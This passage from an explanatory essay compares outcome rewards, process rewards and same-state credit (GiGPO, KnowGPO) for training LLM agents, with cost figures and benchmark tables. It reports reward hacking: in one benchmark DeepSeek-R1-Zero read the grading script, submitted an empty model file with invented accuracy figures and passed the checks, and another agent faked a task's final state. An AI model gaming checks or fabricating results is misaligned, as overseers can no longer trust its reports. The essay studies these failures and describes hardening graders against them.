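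OpenWebRL's main run collected about 54,000 attempts on live websites and used about 300 GPU-hours. Having OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judge whether attempts succeeded cost about $545 for 43,200 verdicts, or 1.3 cents each. At ten steps per attempt, a separate verdict on every step would cost about $5,500. OpenWebRL avoided even the $545 cost by training its own 8-billion-parameter judge on 12,500 attempts labelled by GPT-4.1. Agents trained with the two judges averaged 68.3% and 68.4% on the three benchmarks.

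These figures make DeepSeek's cost objection fairly weak for agents, except where labelling the steps requires extra rollouts.

### Is hacking inevitable?

Long tasks give a policy more chances to add useless steps, but an exact repeat of a page visit or command is easier to detect than a line of mathematical reasoning that contributes nothing.

Step-level or behavioural rewards can be hacked even when they don't come from a neural network. *BIRD-RL* (2026), which trains agents to work with databases, found that adding proxy rewards could cause hacking when the agent debugged SQL queries. Its final training stage rewards only the result of executing the agent's final solution.

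Policies can also hack outcome rewards. Yang, Wu and colleagues also tried Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model, as the judge of finished attempts. The training reward rose higher than with GPT-4.1, but success on the test tasks was substantially lower. The specially trained judge, which was the same size, did not cause this problem. A more accurate version of DeepSeek's claim would be that policies exploit unreliable scorers, whether these score steps or outcomes. Errors in step rewards can also accumulate as the task gets longer.

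### When there is no exact outcome check

Some tasks have no single right result. *Reward Engine* (2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a completion rate of 92% in a weekly report when the source data give 78%. A check that the file exists would pass this report, and a judge model might pass it too if it is well presented.

The outcome can also depend on things outside the agent's control. Yang, Wu and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts by their trained agent and attributed 51 to problems with access or the environment, such as blocked pages. If such an attempt belongs to a group with some successes, outcome-only training lowers the probability of every step in it, including the sensible ones.

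Checking results with a program is more reliable, but an agent with tools may be able to read or change the program. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on tasks such as cleaning data, tracing faults through server logs and speeding up code. Each task had an honest solution, but the environment also offered shortcuts. Separate code recomputed the results and searched the activity logs for cheating.

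In one task, DeepSeek's R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small model. It read the script that would check its submission, found that the script never loaded the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures. The submission passed all the automated checks, and only a recomputation on hidden data exposed it.

| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder versions |
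|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| OpenAI o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The harder versions offered the same shortcuts but required more legitimate work. Exploits also became much more common once tasks formed five-step chains. The fifth step was the first that the grader checked against data hidden from the agent, so the agent could no longer verify its own work.

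DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rule-based rewards partly to avoid reward hacking, yet it cheated more than any other model in the benchmark. This does not prove that outcome rewards taught it to cheat, because even V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining, differed from it in many aspects of later training. Thaman also tested finished models, not policies being trained against these checks. Still, the results show that training with rule-based rewards did not generally prevent R1-Zero from exploiting checkers.

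Outcome checks have a practical advantage because trainers can often repair them. Thaman restricted access to files, protected the grading code, enforced strict output formats and verified intermediate steps. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. A PRM's errors are spread through its parameters, so restricting file access cannot fix them. The same is true of a judge model that decides outcomes on a live website.

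A sound check does not stop an agent from trying to fake a result. *Tmax* (2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter agent that works in a command-line terminal. After reinforcement learning, it could not find the documents it was supposed to process, so it decided to create the expected final state by hand. The attempt scored 0 on the benchmark.

### What agent developers reward

MiniMax argues that outcome rewards alone are not enough for its agents, whose attempts can include thousands of actions. The M2 report gives this reward for each step:

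step reward = α × process reward + β × speed reward + performance reward

The process reward penalises mixed languages and malformed tool calls, and rewards well-structured reasoning. The speed reward is higher for attempts that finish quickly compared with a reference time. The performance reward covers the task itself. α and β are weights.

These process rewards target the agent's behaviour rather than its progress towards finishing the task. Fixed rules could detect malformed calls and mixed languages, but judging the structure of reasoning might require a model. MiniMax does not specify whether a learned model assigns any of these rewards. The reported advantage for each step is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end, minus a baseline. A bonus for well-structured steps could therefore favour extra steps, although the speed reward discourages them. MiniMax's *Forge* account of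 the earlier M2.5 model also describes process rewards, but its advantage formula contains only the speed and performance terms.

OpenWebRL does not reward progress. An attempt earns a positive reward only if the judge accepts the outcome and the responses follow the required format. It earns a negative reward if repeated format errors end it, and zero otherwise. The 4-billion-parameter starting model averaged 39.3% on the three benchmarks. After imitating 412 successful attempts by a larger model, it averaged 52.0%, and reinforcement learning raised this to 68.4%.

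During training, the average number of steps per attempt fell from 14.0 to 8.9, although the reward did not penalise steps. A limit of 15 steps in the first stage probably encouraged this. The initial imitation also helped give the agent enough early successes to learn from, which is what trainers expect step rewards to do. On hard tasks, reinforcement learning added 22.3 points after imitation and only 2.3 without it. The study shows that an agent can do well without progress rewards, but it does not show that they would have made the agent worse, because it had no run with them.

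Reports from other developers are similarly cautious. In *Intern-S2-Preview*, errors in individual steps can only reduce the credit for a success. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) does give a process reward to a tool-using agent with 35 billion parameters, but finds it informative mainly for failed attempts, which the reward can rank by how close they came to success. In failed attempts, the outcome also does the least to correct a mistaken step score.

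### Step credit without a step reward model

A trainer can get step-level credit from outcomes alone by comparing what different attempts did in the same situation. Ordinary GRPO already does a little of this. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves that when several attempts begin with identical text, the combined update to that text depends on their average outcome. Suppose one attempt in a group of four succeeds and gets an advantage of +1.5, while each failure gets −0.5. If the successful attempt shares its first step with one of the failures, that step gets an average of +0.5. The proof assumes a particular form of the loss and one update per batch, and the experiments were in mathematics. If an agent writes new reasoning before each click, its attempts will probably share little text.

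Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO) requires only that the agent reached the same state, not that it wrote the same text on the way there. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, describe four stages:

1. The agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets an ordinary GRPO advantage.
2. The training code collects all the actions that the agent took from each state, across attempts and within them.
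3. Each action gets the discounted return that followed it, minus the average for all actions taken from that state. The training code may also divide by the standard deviation.
4. The action's final advantage is the sum of the two.

Suppose an agent in the kettle shop opens the wrong kettle from the results page, goes back, opens the right one and buys it. In another attempt, it clicks "next page" and never buys anything. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, the actions on the results page compare as follows:

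| Action | Discounted return | Return minus average |
|---|---|---|
| Open the right kettle | 0.90 | +0.33 |
| Open the wrong kettle | 0.81 | +0.24 |
| Go to the next page | 0 | −0.57 |

The wrong kettle still gets positive credit because a purchase followed it, but it gets less than the right one. The discount also reduces the credit for loops. In an attempt that makes ten laps and then buys, the nine decisions to go back from the product page have returns between 0.38 and 0.86, while adding the kettle to the cart has a return of 0.95. Looping cannot earn extra reward because every return comes from the final outcome.

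These are average success rates over three runs, for the version that does not divide by the standard deviation:

| Model and method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, GiGPO | 86.1% | 67.4% |
| 7 billion parameters, GRPO | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| 7 billion parameters, GiGPO | 90.2% | 75.2% |

The extra calculations took about half a second of each 363-second training round. On WebShop, iStar's learned implicit rewards beat GiGPO by less than the variation between runs, so a learned step reward has not yet shown a clear advantage there.

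### Do states recur often enough?

GiGPO can compare actions only if the agent reaches the same state more than once. In ALFWorld, fewer than 35% of the state groups contained only one step. *Gated-BEPO* (2026), a related method, could use shared states for 72% of the recorded steps in ALFWorld and 81% in WebShop by the end of training. Both environments are simulations with a limited set of observations.

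Comparable steps are harder to find in open-ended search. Chen, Lu and colleagues collected 5,922 attempts at search questions and grouped steps whose retrieved text was very similar. Although this test is looser than an exact match, 79.4% of the groups contained only one step, with nothing to compare it with. When they grouped steps by the facts the agent had established so far, the share of single-step groups fell to 19.0%.

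They then trained Qwen3-8B with several methods. The table shows accuracy on four sets of search questions.

| Training method | Xbench-2505 | Xbench-2510 | BrowseComp-ZH | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 39.0% | 29.0% | 30.1% | 31.1% |
| GRPO | 46.0% | 34.0% | 32.9% | 35.0% |
| GiGPO | 44.0% | 35.0% | 37.3% | 35.0% |
| KnowGPO, step weight 0 | 45.0% | 28.0% | 34.0% | 34.0% |
| KnowGPO, step weight 0.3 | 48.0% | 36.0% | 38.8% | 40.2% |

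GiGPO clearly beat GRPO on only one of the four sets, which fits the objection that states seldom recur. KnowGPO did best on all four. However, the version with a step weight of 0 scored 6 points lower than GRPO on Xbench-2510, even though the paper's formula gives both the same advantages, so gaps of a few points in this table may be noise.

Feng, Xue and colleagues point out that GiGPO falls back to GRPO when no states match. The more serious gap is in groups where every attempt fails. *PGPO* (2026) notes that GiGPO's step credit still comes from each attempt's own outcome, so failed attempts give it little basis for distinguishing one action from another. Newer methods recover some of the missing signal by estimating the value of states from the whole batch. One of them, described in *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026),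 still depends on recurring states, and its developers have not yet tested it on more open-ended web tasks.

### Leave them out, or use them under constraints?

The case for leaving out learned step rewards is that agents need a reliable outcome verifier anyway, so developers can spend their effort on that. OpenWebRL's agent learned to use live websites from judged outcomes after a small amount of imitation. Where states recur, GiGPO supplies step credit with almost no extra computation and without a second scorer to exploit. Adding a PRM gives the policy more scoring errors to exploit, and these errors earn it the most reward on long tasks, the ones the PRM was supposed to help with.

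One argument for neural process rewards is that if a judge model decides whether a web task succeeded, training already depends on a neural reward, and DeepSeek's choice of exact rules over learned scores is no longer available. Outcome rewards also give the least information about long tasks with few successes, and same-state comparisons help little there if the pages keep changing. In Zhao and colleagues' video-editing experiments, training with step rewards that were gradually phased out gave an average score of 0.568 on the three shorter kinds of task, compared with 0.559 for outcome rewards alone. On the longest kind, it raised the score by 0.141 over the untrained model, compared with 0.050 for outcome rewards alone. On this view, step rewards are worth using if their total is bounded, if they reward checkable facts where possible, and if they end before the policy learns to exploit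 them.

The first position currently seems stronger for tasks of up to about 30 steps with a good verifier, and the second for much longer tasks where success is rare. The evidence for the second comes mainly from one study of video editing. That study used step rewards from a judge model and did not include same-state credit.

A direct comparison could decide between them. It would train copies of one web agent, from the same checkpoint and with the same outcome verifier, in three ways:

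- with outcome rewards alone
- with outcome rewards and same-state credit
- with outcome rewards and a PRM that has a bounded total, regular retraining and a weight that falls to zero

Each version would need several runs and the same total budget, including whatever the PRM uses. The tasks should include long ones that the agent rarely completes at first, on pages that change between visits. A simulated site would let developers measure true success with a hidden database check that no version had trained against. If the PRM version beat same-state credit on the long tasks by more than the spread between runs, without needing more steps per success, the constraints would have made the PRM worth using. If it beat only the outcome-only version, developers would do better with same-state credit.
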